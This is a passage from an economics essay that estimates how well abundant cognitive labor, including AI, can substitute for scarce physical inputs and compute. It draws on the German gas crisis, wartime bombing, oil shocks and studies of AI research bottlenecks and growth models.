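The bottleneck may also lead to more tasks being automated. Farboodi, Koh and Xia's *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that improve as they gather data and eventually take over every task, even though the tasks are complements. This result requires machines to be able to improve without limit at every task. It also concerns growth over time, while the ceiling formula describes a single moment in that process.

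Small early gains from AI are therefore consistent with a low ceiling, but we should also expect them if much larger gains come later. At σ = 0.3, making the first third of the economy free adds 19 percent to output, while making the second third free adds about another 35 percent. *Workflows and Automation* finds a similar pattern within jobs. Workers keep doing some tasks that a machine could do, because the practice makes them better at the tasks it can't do. Automating the first few tasks in a group linked this way adds little, and automating the rest adds more.

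Finally, better thinking could make each machine produce more. The formula holds the output of the noncognitive tasks fixed, so it leaves out inventions such as a press that runs twice as fast. If inventions let every machine and worker in those tasks produce 50 percent more, the ceiling would also rise by 50 percent. The gain at σ = 0.3 would then be 78 percent instead of 19, with most of it coming from the inventions.

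The formula already counts the gain from running existing equipment better, since planning and coordination are among the tasks that become free. This gives us a rough way to check σ. In the stamping factory, perfect planning raised output 1.85-fold by eliminating idle hours and scrap. If cognitive work makes up a third of the factory's costs, the formula gives that result only when σ is about 0.6. If σ is instead 0.3, perfect planning would get at most 19 percent more out of the machines and manual workers we already have. People who run factories, warehouses and hospitals can probably judge whether that is true of theirs.

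## How tightly do physical shortages bind in practice?

Sudden shortages offer another way to estimate σ. When a country loses its gas supply or a factory stops receiving parts, the other inputs change little for a while, so the fall in output shows how well they can make up for the missing one. Halving the presses in the stamping factory changes the ratio of planners to presses as much as doubling the planners would, so either change can be used to estimate σ. Nobody has doubled the amount of thinking in a whole economy, but wars and disasters have often cut off physical inputs.

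### Germany without Russian gas

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germany bought about 55 percent of its gas from Russia and had no terminal for receiving liquefied gas by ship. Two weeks into the war, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues forecast in *What if?* (2022) that a sudden stop of Russian energy imports would lower German GDP by 0.5 to 3 percent. Studies paid for by trade unions and business associations put the loss at 6 to 12 percent.

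Russia cut gas deliveries to Germany sharply in June 2022 and stopped them at the end of August. According to *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann 2023), German GDP grew by almost 2 percent that year, though it shrank by 0.4 percent in the last quarter and then stagnated. Moll and Schularick were assessing their own forecast, since both had worked on *What if?*. Nobody knows how fast Germany would have grown with Russian gas, so we can't tell from these figures whether the loss was 1 percent or 3 percent. But a loss of 12 percent is not credible, because it would mean that the economy would otherwise have grown by about 12 percent.

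Between July 2022 and March 2023, the missing Russian gas amounted to 41 percent of Germany's usual consumption. Extra imports from Norway and other countries came to 33 percent, and users cut their consumption by 20 percent, which left some gas to store. Industry used 26 percent less. Output in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals fell by nearly 20 percent, but the rest of industry shrank only slightly, partly because firms could buy gas-intensive materials abroad. The chemical company BASF, whose chief executive had warned that a cutoff might destroy the entire economy, made less ammonia in Germany and more at its plants in other countries. Households turned down their heating. Mild weather explains less than 13 percent of the gas saved in 2022.

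Government policy helped too. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, points out that forecasts like these assume people still face high prices, and that governments often prevent this. Germany instead paid households a sum based on their past consumption. If the price of gas rose from 5 to 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, a household that used to burn 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year received €1,040 and still saved 25 cents for every kilowatt-hour it cut. Under a price cap of 12 cents, it would have saved only 12 cents.

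Imports made the shortage much less severe. *Economic consequences of a sudden stop of energy imports*, one of the more pessimistic forecasts, put the direct loss at 3.2 to 8 percent of GDP, but at only 1.2 to 3 percent if Germany could easily replace Russian gas with other imports. Much of the disagreement was therefore about trade rather than how well German factories could cope with less gas. Germany got its liquefied gas by outbidding other buyers, which the world as a whole can't do. Substitution failed where the alternatives were also scarce. Moll and colleagues had expected power plants to use 45 percent less gas, but they used only 2 percent less, because drought and problems at French nuclear plants had reduced other sources of electricity.

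### What a small input can tell us

Gas made up only about 1 percent of German spending before the crisis. Moll and colleagues use the CES formula to show that, with a share this small, even slight substitution greatly reduces the loss from a shortage. If σ is 0, a 20 percent cut in gas lowers output by 20 percent, however small gas's share of spending. If σ is 0.05, the loss is 2.7 percent. The table extends their calculation to a group of inputs that makes up two thirds of costs, like the noncognitive tasks in Jones and Tonetti's example.

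| σ | Output loss if the input is 1% of costs | That input's cost share after the cut | Output loss if the inputs are 67% of costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 41% | 18% |
| 0.14 | 0.5% | 4% | 16% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 1% | 14% |

Gas rose from about 1 percent to about 4 percent of Germany's total spending, which fits a σ of roughly 0.14. This estimate is crude because the price depended on the whole European market and the formula leaves out imports of gas-intensive goods. Still, it suggests that Germany got through the winter despite a very low σ.

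The last column shows that an economy that lost a fifth of all its machines and manual labor would lose 14 to 20 percent of its output at any of these values of σ. People who cite the gas crisis as proof that bottlenecks are weak are generalizing from an input that was a tiny part of the economy. The crisis shows that losing a necessary input doesn't always stop everything that depends on it. But it is little evidence of how much an economy could gain from extra thinking if physical inputs in general were scarce.

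### Parts from Japan

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami struck northeastern Japan, and the country's manufacturing output fell about 15 percent within a month. *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks* (Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar, 2015) studied the effect on factories in the United States, especially those owned by Japanese companies. Inputs from Japan made up 22 percent of the Japanese-owned firms' costs, compared with 1 percent for other firms.

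The firms' output fell almost exactly as much as their imports of parts, and without delay. At the low point in May, output was about 53 percent below normal. Boehm and colleagues had no monthly output figures, so they used the firms' exports to Canada and Mexico as a proxy, but separate data on car production show a similar drop of 59 percent. Economists who model trade typically assume a σ of 1 or more. With a σ of 1, losing half of all imported parts, which made up about 35 percent of costs, would have lowered output by only 22 percent.

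The proportional drop in output suggests that σ is low because these firms kept most of their workers, so they had plenty of labor and still couldn't produce more. If a firm loses half its parts and also sends half its workers home, its output will fall by half whatever σ is. Boehm and colleagues estimate a σ of 0.2 between Japanese parts and other materials, and 0.03 between materials and the combination of labor and machines. For other American firms that used Japanese inputs, the estimated σ between materials was higher, at 0.4 to 0.6.

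The contrast with gas makes sense because Norwegian gas burns much like Russian gas, while a transmission designed for one car won't fit another. Japanese subsidiaries bought most of their parts from within their own company, and many of those parts were probably specialized. The only real remedy was to wait for Japanese suppliers to recover, and output returned to normal after about six months.

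The wait also limits what we can learn from these estimates. A carmaker that expects its parts back by autumn has little reason to redesign the car. If the Japanese factories had closed for good, the American ones would presumably have found new suppliers within a year or two, and σ over that period would have been higher. But for the first few months after a shock, a σ close to zero seems realistic for specialized parts, even when engineers and workers are available.

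### Ball bearings and oil

During the Second World War, American planners looked for industries whose destruction would cripple Germany's war effort. One of their top choices was ball bearings, because plants around the town of Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's supply. According to *The CBO Plan*, a chapter of the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, they thought that Germany had no stocks of bearings, that the effects would begin within a month, and that the shortage would eventually reach all high-speed equipment.

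The first raid, in August 1943, cut ball-bearing production at Schweinfurt to 35 percent of its earlier level. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report* (1945), which drew on German records and interviews with officials, found no evidence that the attacks on ball bearings had "any measurable effect on essential war production." The Germans had substantial stocks, but they also redesigned equipment to use other kinds of bearings and moved production to scattered sites. Machine tools were harder to destroy than the factory buildings around them, which made rebuilding easier.

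The economist Mancur Olson attributed the failure to substitution. According to a VoxEU column on his work, German industry had used many ball bearings where plain bearings, which have no rolling parts, would have worked. Olson argued that only some uses of a good are essential, not the good itself. Britain's food supply is another example. By 1942, its food imports had fallen to half their level early in the war, but calories eaten per person hardly changed.

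German industry also had a lot of slack. Many factories ran only one shift a day, so managers could often replace a bombed machine with an idle one. Organizing this took thought, but it also required spare machines. Managers of a stamping factory whose presses already ran around the clock would have found it much harder.

Oil turned out differently. The planners estimated fairly accurately that destroying thirteen large synthetic fuel plants would cut Germany's oil supply by about a quarter, and that stocks and substitutes could delay the full effect by no more than four months. After the attacks began in May 1944, monthly output at the synthetic plants fell from 316,000 to 17,000 tons in September, and the Germans used up nearly all their stocks in six months. They cut back pilot training for lack of fuel, and in early 1945 Soviet troops overran 1,200 German tanks that had run out of gasoline.

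The Germans responded to the loss of oil as energetically as they had to the loss of bearings. They put up to 350,000 people to work on repairs, dispersal and underground plants. The largest plant, Leuna, was partly running again about ten days after the first attack. But the bombers came back 21 times, and it averaged 9 percent of capacity from then on. By contrast, heavy losses of aircraft had forced the Americans to leave Schweinfurt alone for four months. The comparison doesn't isolate σ, since German industry might have run short of bearings too if the bombers had returned as often.

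Still, oil was probably harder to replace than ball bearings, because engineers could design aircraft with fewer bearings but every tank needed energy to run. Germany was already using synthetic fuel as a substitute for the crude oil it lacked. The synthetic fuel plants also made much of the nitrogen for explosives, and when nitrogen ran short, the Germans filled shells with a mixture of explosives and rock salt.

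Olson thought substitution worked best in rich economies that lost only part of their supply of a good, because people could give up the least important uses first. If so, σ falls as a shortage gets worse. Evidence from a 20 percent cut may then overstate how well an economy with a thousand times as much thinking per machine could substitute. Harrison and Voth conclude that the bombing as a whole did crack Germany's economy, but only after the Allies had spent far more time and effort than they had expected.

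### Energy before and after the oil shocks

Energy prices offer a longer test than a war, which gives inventors only a few months or years to respond. In *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021) conclude from US data that the short-run σ between energy and the combination of capital and labor is very low. When oil became scarce in the 1970s, buyers mostly paid more instead of using much less. According to Moll and colleagues, spending on oil rose from about 1.5 percent to 7 percent of world GDP.

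Hassler and colleagues also find that energy-saving technical change accelerated sharply just as the oil shocks hit. From this they infer that energy and other inputs are significantly substitutable in the long run, even though they hardly are in the short run. The timing suggests that higher prices drove the change, but they may not have been the only cause, since the US government also introduced fuel-economy standards for cars in the 1970s.

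A "putty-clay" model can reconcile both findings. A firm can choose how much energy a machine will need before buying it, while the design is soft like putty, but afterward that need is fixed, like baked clay. Casey (2017) adds inventors who respond to prices to this idea, and the resulting model matches both the short-run and the long-run response of US energy use. Suppose a haulage company replaces a tenth of its trucks every year with new ones that use 30 percent less fuel than the old ones. It saves 3 percent of its fuel in the first year and 30 percent after ten years. If we measured σ after one year, we would conclude that the company could barely save fuel.

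### Thinking as a way to raise σ

Most of these workarounds began with cognitive labor. German engineers had to work out which machines could do without ball bearings, and BASF had to work out where else it could make ammonia. If AI makes such work very cheap, it could replace some scarce machines using methods people already know, which is the kind of substitution most estimates of σ measure. It could also speed up the search for methods that need fewer machines. Measured over five or ten years, σ would then be higher than without AI, even if it was no higher in the first month.

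Daron Acemoglu's theory of directed technical change gives a formal version of this argument. It adds two terms to the CES formula:

Y = (a(A × K)^r + (1−a)(B × C)^r)^(1/r)

As before, K is physical capital and C is cognitive labor. Technology determines how productive each machine is, measured by A, and how productive each unit of cognitive labor is, measured by B. Inventors work on whichever offers the larger reward. Raising A by 1 percent raises output by 1 percent times capital's cost share. When σ is below 1 and cognitive labor becomes plentiful, capital's cost share rises, so inventions that get more out of each machine become more valuable.

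Suppose the two inputs have equal weights and σ is 0.5. At the start, doubling A or doubling B would each raise output by a third. Once there is ten times as much thinking, doubling A raises output by 83 percent, while doubling B raises it by only 5 percent. Inventors therefore focus on improving machines. As machines improve, capital's share falls again, and in simple versions of the theory it keeps falling until both kinds of research are equally profitable. In this example, capital's share returns to 50 percent once machines are ten times as productive. Output is then ten times its original level, compared with 1.8 times without the inventions.

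A constant cost share is what we would see if σ were 1, so the theory is a reason to think that the long-run σ between capital and labor might be higher than most estimates suggest. Abundant AI could make the process faster than it was in the 1970s, when higher oil prices gave engineers a reason to save energy but didn't increase the number of engineers. AI would make machine-saving inventions more valuable and also provide the labor to look for them.

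However, the theory predicts where inventors will put their effort, not how much they will achieve. The energy evidence is encouraging, but energy made up only a few percent of costs, and saving on machines and manual work in general is a much bigger task.

### Delays that thinking can't remove

Even a perfect design saves nothing until factories build it. If AI invented a truck that used half as much fuel, the haulage company would still save only 5 percent of its fuel in the first year at its usual rate of replacement. It could replace its old trucks sooner only if truck makers built new ones faster, and they would need more machines to do that. Germany started planning gas terminals as soon as Russia invaded Ukraine. The first one opened almost ten months later, in mid-December, and the new terminals supplied only about 3 percent of normal gas consumption that winter. The underground fuel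 plants that Germany began in 1944 were still unfinished when the Second World War ended.

Testing also takes time. Simulation can weed out bad designs, so engineers may need to build fewer prototypes. But they still have to run a new bearing for a long time to learn whether it wears out early, because they don't yet understand wear well enough to rely on calculations. Better theories could shorten some of these tests, but people will probably still insist on physical tests where a mistake would be expensive or dangerous.

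Physical laws limit what any redesign can save. A ton of ammonia contains about 180 kilograms of hydrogen, however the plant is designed. Engineers can get the hydrogen from water instead of natural gas, but splitting water takes a lot of electricity, so this replaces one physical input with another. The total supply of energy then matters most. Much substitution works like this, including most of what Germany did in 2022. Germany's response shows that an economy can get around a shortage of one physical input, which is easier than getting around a shortage of all of them.

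However, these shortages came as a surprise, and much of the delay came from starting late. Germany could have built its terminals years earlier but had decided against it. If AI makes cognitive labor abundant over several years, firms can see the change coming and order machines, run tests and redesign products before the shortage of physical inputs becomes severe. The near-zero elasticities from the months after an earthquake are therefore too low for a foreseeable change, provided that firms prepare for it.

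## In AI research, can more thinking replace computing power?

Most evidence on how well labor replaces machines comes from industries where people also lift, drive and assemble. AI research isolates cognitive labor better, because researchers mostly think and communicate, and the machines they need are computer chips. Estimating σ between researchers and computing power, or compute, is therefore the most direct attempt so far to measure how well cognitive labor substitutes for a machine input. The estimate also affects forecasts of AI, because AI systems that took over the research might keep speeding it up on existing chips if σ is high, but would soon be limited by how many experiments they could run if σ is low.

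### What researchers need the chips for

A researcher who thinks of a better way to train an AI model usually can't tell by reasoning alone whether it will work. The obvious test is to train one model with the change and one without it, then compare them. Together, such tests use a lot of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs. The other 90 percent went to experiments, meaning training that did not directly shape a released model. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar.

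Researchers can use this compute more efficiently. They can test an idea in a training run a hundredth of the size, and so run a hundred tests with the compute of one full-size run. They can also choose more carefully which ideas to test, as the laboratory that ranked its hypotheses did, and stop failing runs early. If half of all runs fail and this becomes clear a tenth of the way through, stopping them then saves 45 percent of the compute. If better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability.

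Small tests can mislead, however, because some improvements help mainly in large models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that accounts for an almost 7,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training. Researchers who tested those changes only on small models would probably have underrated them.

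This does not necessarily rule out small experiments. If a change saves 10 percent of the compute at one model size and 20 percent at ten times that size, a researcher can guess that it will save even more in a larger model. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note that some extrapolation from very small models already works and that more research could plausibly improve it. The main dispute is over how far researchers can extrapolate.

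### Two models and two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected 27 observations for 2014–2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or the Chinese company DeepSeek. They estimated σ with the standard method, looking at how much compute per employee rose as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

Their first model combines researchers and compute in the CES formula. It gives a σ of 2.58, which would make thinking a very good substitute for compute. The second model replaces compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest systems:

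E = x × (research compute / training compute)

E is the number of these near-frontier experiments, and x measures how far researchers can rely on smaller ones. If results from experiments at a thousandth of full size carry over reliably to full size, x is 1,000. The estimated σ in this model is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

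Both answers come from the same fall in the price of compute. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company keeps the same staff but uses 100 times as much compute for research. Its largest training run also grows 100-fold. Compute per researcher has risen 100-fold in response to a tenfold fall in price, so σ between researchers and compute is 2. But an experiment near the size of the largest run now needs 100 times the compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much. The company still runs as many of these experiments per researcher as before, so σ between researchers and experiments is 0.

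Whitfill and Wu do not settle on either model. The first has somewhat better data behind it. But if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not change the estimate, and it changes the estimate completely.

### How much depends on one ratio

The biggest weakness is the figure for research compute. Whitfill and Wu estimated how much compute each company used to train its models and assumed that research used a third as much. They took this ratio from a press report about OpenAI's 2024 spending and applied it to all four companies in every year. In the second model, this amounts to assuming that each company's number of near-frontier experiments never changed, even though σ depends on how that number responds to prices. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

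Suppose that, in the example, research compute actually started at three times training compute and fell to a third of it. Training compute still grew 100-fold, so research compute grew only 11-fold. The first model would then give a σ of about 1.05 and the second about 0.95. An error in this ratio could therefore produce the whole disagreement between the models.

Nobody outside the companies knows whether the ratio moved like that. If OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development compute for experiments in 2024, its ratio was 9 to 1 rather than 1 to 3, though the two figures may define training differently. An error of the same size every year would do no harm, but a discrepancy this large for one company in one year is a reason to doubt that the same ratio holds for every company and year.

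The first estimate also depends on how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated it differently, σ in the first model fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make researchers and compute weak complements instead of strong substitutes. If better algorithms let each chip do more research, compute has become cheaper than its rental price suggests, and the same purchases imply a lower σ.

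Much of the other data also involves guesswork. Headcounts include employees who do no research. Wages for Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI after 2018 come from job advertisements, salary websites and similar sources, and the chips each company used in each year are uncertain. With Whitfill and Wu's wider margin of error, the second estimate could lie between about −0.9 and 0.7, so the bottleneck could be moderate even under the model that points to a severe one.

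Finally, the data can't separate substitution from technical change. AI companies bought more chips because chips got cheaper, but also because they learned that larger models work better. That discovery made compute more useful at any price, so it would raise the first estimate even if researchers were a poor substitute for chips. Economists who study capital and labor have the same problem, but they can compare thousands of factories, while this data covers only four companies, all of which were growing fast.

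### Would a trillion researchers help?

Before these estimates existed, researchers at Epoch AI argued that compute would probably be a bottleneck. They acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate of σ for AI research, but pointed out that complementary inputs are common elsewhere in the economy. They cited a σ of 0.7 between capital and labor, from an early version of Oberfield and Raval's work on US manufacturing. They concluded that, at this value, an acceleration driven by software alone would die out before AI became ten times as efficient.

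Tom Davidson's reply, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), rests largely on what a low σ implies in an extreme case. If output in the CES formula is the speed at which AI software improves, and the number of chips is fixed, then that speed has a ceiling whenever σ is below 1.

| σ | Speed with 1,000 times the thinking, equal weights | Ceiling, equal weights | Ceiling if compute is two thirds of research spending |
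|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5 | 2.6 |
| 0.83 | 10 | about 30 | about 8 |
| 0.91 | 18 | about 1,000 | about 60 |
| 1 | 32 | no limit | no limit |

At σ = 0.7, a trillion brilliant, tireless researchers would make AI software improve only about five times as fast as today. Davidson considers any ceiling on this speedup below 10 times implausible and doubts ceilings below 30, given how much such researchers could do to shrink, redesign and cut short their experiments. With equal weights, a ceiling of at least 30 requires a σ of about 0.83 or more.

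Davidson also mentions a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster a company would make progress if everyone were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast. If they are right, an improvement within the human range would already exceed the ceiling of five. The usual estimates of σ measure the effect of having more workers, which may be much smaller than the effect of having better ones.

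These are intuitions about situations nobody has seen, and Davidson accepts that a skeptic could believe in a low ceiling. The σ implied by a given ceiling also depends on the equal weights. Tadepalli cites an estimate that compute makes up about two thirds of research spending, and with that share a ceiling of 30 requires a σ of about 0.89.

The implausible ceilings may instead mean that σ changes as thinking becomes more abundant. Davidson warns that a σ of 0.7 could be accurate for small changes and still be useless for predicting the ceiling. The exact value matters less for a thousandfold increase, where the speeds in the table differ only about threefold between a σ of 0.83 and a σ of 1.

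Davidson also doubts that researchers need experiments near full size. Over the previous decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell significantly. If researchers needed these experiments, algorithms should have improved more slowly, and Davidson argues that they did not. This is evidence against a σ near zero, but not conclusive. If many improvements help mainly at large scale, as Gundlach's results suggest, larger training runs could have made each improvement more valuable and hidden a slowdown.

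Researchers can also switch to work that needs fewer large experiments, such as improving the software around a finished model. That would raise σ over time, much as new techniques do in manufacturing. Engineers need years to reorganize a factory, but Davidson suggests that fast AI researchers could reorganize their work in days or weeks.

### When people are the scarce input

AI research may also run short of human thinking if AI can do only some of the cognitive tasks. Cunningham and colleagues cite Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) for the point that bottlenecks make extra compute for AI researchers less valuable if compute grows much faster than human labor. Judging which ideas are worth pursuing, for example, might still need people. By the ceiling formula, if σ between research tasks is 0.5, research can at most double when AI makes half of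 the work free, and grow at most tenfold when AI makes 90 percent of it free.

Tadepalli models this kind of bottleneck. In the model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research a given amount of compute yields on those tasks. With chips and staff fixed, AI progress can keep accelerating only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough.

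If AI could do 90 percent of the tasks and all the human researchers moved to the other 10 percent, research output could rise about 370-fold at Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, but only if AI labor on its own tasks were practically unlimited. AI would have to be very efficient to supply that much labor. If it learned to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips would have to cover more work, and research output could never exceed what the existing human and AI researchers supply together.

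The value of 0.61 is based on estimates for capital and labor in the US economy, not on data from AI research. Tadepalli states that no estimate of σ between research tasks exists and borrows the number from *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy. *GATE* uses a value near the middle of the range from 0.45 to 0.87 that Knoblach and co-authors estimated.

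In Tadepalli's simulations, uncertainty about σ explains only 2 percent of the uncertainty about whether progress keeps accelerating, while uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves explains 45 percent. With the other settings at their central values, AI's range of tasks grows fast enough to sustain the acceleration even if σ is zero.

But compute bottlenecks could still matter. The model includes the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute for their experiments, which Tadepalli names as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. The model's σ describes how well AI thinking makes up for scarce human thinking, while Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well thinking of any kind makes up for scarce experiments.

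### How companies could find out

Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive, and Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, describe the evidence on compute bottlenecks as mixed. Both groups want companies to disclose how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues also ask for headcounts that separate researchers from engineers, and for data on experimental compute by research area and year. They found no data on how much companies spend on running AI systems that do research.

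OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This may be evidence that thinking can substitute for experiments. As AI improves, each chip does more useful thinking, so if the two are substitutes, we would expect companies to shift compute toward thinking. But we would see the same shift if AI had only recently become good enough to write research code, much as new uses probably raised spending on computers in the 1990s.

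An experiment would be more informative. A company could give its teams random amounts of labor and experimental compute and compare their progress. Since this is expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labor instead of people, or asking managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. The answer for doubling both would help show how much duplicated effort, rather than a shortage of one input, slows progress.

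Doubling the number of researchers may be too small a change to show much about σ, though. If researchers and compute have equal weights, doubling the researchers raises output by 33 percent at σ = 0.5 and by 46 percent at σ = 2. Few managers could guess precisely enough to tell these apart. With 100 times as many researchers, output would double at σ = 0.5 and rise 30-fold at σ = 2. A company can't hire 100 times its staff for a month, but it could run 100 times as many AI agents on a project while keeping the compute for experiments fixed.

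### Factories and farms

Even if such a trial found a σ well above 1, a shortage of presses could still limit the stamping factory. AI researchers use compute to get information, and they can often get the same information with less compute. They can answer a question about a full-sized training run with one a hundredth of the size, but a factory can't make a car door with a press a hundredth of the size. Davidson argues against applying a low σ from manufacturing to AI research, because a washing-machine factory has no clear equivalent of a smaller experiment and less to gain from optimizing every step. These differences are an equally good reason not to apply a high σ from AI research to factories.

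Farming uses land for both research and production. A plant breeder can test new kinds of wheat on small plots, and choosing more carefully what to sow there could save a lot of land. But growing wheat for a city still takes whole fields every year. A high σ in AI research would therefore be encouraging for agricultural and industrial research, at least where small tests predict full-scale results. It would be little evidence that more thinking could replace the fields and machines that produce most of the output.

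A σ near zero would mean that AI researchers can't do without experiments near full size, perhaps because large models behave differently from small ones. It also wouldn't show that factories face an equally strict limit, since engineers who design presses may have better theories to calculate from.

AI researchers can also get more out of existing machines unusually quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability by about two thirds each year. A company can install a better algorithm on the chips it already owns, but to get a better press, it needs someone to build a new machine.

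## Can machines that build machines outgrow the bottleneck?

Unlimited cognitive labor can raise the output of a given stock of machines only so far. But the economy can use part of that output to build more machines, which then produce more output. A limit on output per machine therefore doesn't limit growth, as long as the economy can make more of everything it runs short of.

### Growth from reinvestment

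Suppose an economy has 250 units of capital and produces 100 units of output a year. It invests 20 of them, and 5 percent of its capital wears out each year. Jones and Tonetti use these proportions in their simulations. Of the 20 units invested, 12.5 replace worn-out capital and 7.5 are additional, so the capital stock grows by 3 percent. If output keeps pace with capital:

growth = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − wear

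Now suppose free cognitive labor raises output from the same machines by half, to 150, which is the most it can do if cognitive labor makes up a third of costs and σ is 0.5. Investing a fifth of output now provides 30 units, 17.5 of which add to the stock of machines, and growth rises to 7 percent. If the economy instead invests half its output, it adds 62.5 units a year and grows by 25 percent.

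| Gain from free thinking | Share of output invested | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 3% | 23 years |
| None | 50% | 15% | 5 years |
| 19% | 20% | 4.5% | 16 years |
| 50% | 20% | 7% | 10 years |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 3 years |

A one-time gain in output per machine thus raises growth permanently. But investing half of output raises growth more than unlimited cognitive labor does, even without AI. Why don't countries already invest that much?

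The table assumes that output keeps pace with the number of machines, which requires machines to do the manual work as well. Otherwise the supply of human labor becomes the next limit. Suppose the amount of manual labor is fixed, manual labor and machines start with equal weights, and σ between them is 0.5. If the economy starts with an output of 150 and invests a fifth of its output, it stops growing once it has 3.8 times as many machines, because all its investment then goes into replacing worn-out ones. By then, output has risen by only 58 percent. Investing half would multiply the machines by 11 and output by 1.8, and no rate of investment could quite double output.

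Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gives the same reason why people now consume about four fifths of what they produce: more factories would be of little use without more workers. Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, expects robots to remove this limit once AI can do all the cognitive work that people do.

Robots are themselves capital, so an economy that uses them needs more capital for the same output. Binder's example is a $30,000 robot that replaces a worker paid $30 an hour. At 2,000 hours a year, the worker earns $60,000. If labor gets two thirds of output, output per worker is $90,000 and, at the ratio above, capital per worker is $225,000. One robot per worker would add 13 percent to the capital stock, which would lower growth from 7 to about 5.6 percent, or from 25 to about 21 percent, and somewhat further if robots wear out faster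 than other capital.

Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can replicate themselves, would dramatically raise growth. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone.

### Seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti estimate how much past growth depended on machines taking over more tasks. In their model, firms give each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper, and σ between tasks is 0.3.

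A firm switches a task from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so it gains nothing at first. It gains later as the machine improves faster than the worker. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in US private business since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. At that rate, a robot that cost as much per weld as a human welder when the firm switched would cost half as much 20 years later.

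They split productivity growth into two parts:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's cost share × machines' lead over people

The baseline covers everything except automation, including improvements in people's own performance, and is about −0.1 percent a year. With a capital share of 0.35 and a lead of 3.6 points, the total is about 1.2 percent, which matches the official figure.

Jones and Tonetti then calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks. The machines' tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share fell to almost zero, instead of reaching 42 percent. Further improvements would then have added almost nothing, and productivity would have grown 87 percent less between 1950 and 2023. If this is right, an economy that only built more and better machines for the same tasks would soon stall.

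The estimate depends heavily on how fast machines took over tasks, which no statistical office measures. Jones and Tonetti therefore had a chatbot, OpenAI's Deep Research tool, list the essential tasks in each industry and rate how far machines had taken over each one, decade by decade. By its ratings, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. The printed instructions for the car industry refer to "the fraction of farms" that had automated each task, presumably a leftover from the version for agriculture.

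If the true rate of automation was half what the chatbot reported, the machines' lead shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti report no figure for the lost growth in that case. The loss also depends on σ. It is 57 percent of productivity growth at σ = 0.1 and 134 percent at σ = 0.5. A loss above 100 percent would mean that productivity fell.

The headline result has also changed between versions. The January 2026 draft attributed essentially all productivity growth to automation, and Jones and Tonetti called the chatbot's estimates the key "weak link" in their results. According to a summary of their February talk, automation accounts for around half of past growth, though that may be a different measure. Machines taking over new tasks was plausibly essential to growth, but 87 percent is much too precise.

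### Slow acceleration or an explosion

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future. In their model, research produces ideas, ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. They consider two speeds at which machines might improve.

If machines improve as they have in private business as a whole, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060, people are 13 percent richer than they would be with steady growth. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, with a lead of 9.5 percentage points a year, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060 if machines can take over every task. Infinite income is impossible in reality, but nothing in the model stops growth from accelerating, and the model leaves out land and energy.

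The fast simulation begins in 2020 with growth already at 4.2 percent, so its dates are better read as years since machines began improving that fast. In a newer run, from Jones's slides for a May 2026 talk also called *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, growth in the fast case reaches 13 percent by 2040, while the slow case hardly changes.

Some tasks may always need people. Jones and Tonetti say machines could take several decades to master work such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. If people have to do 3 percent of tasks forever, growth eventually falls to about half a percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. They say they chose that rate by introspection. Reserving these tasks for people makes no visible difference for 75 years in the slow case,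 but in the fast case it determines whether growth explodes around 2060.

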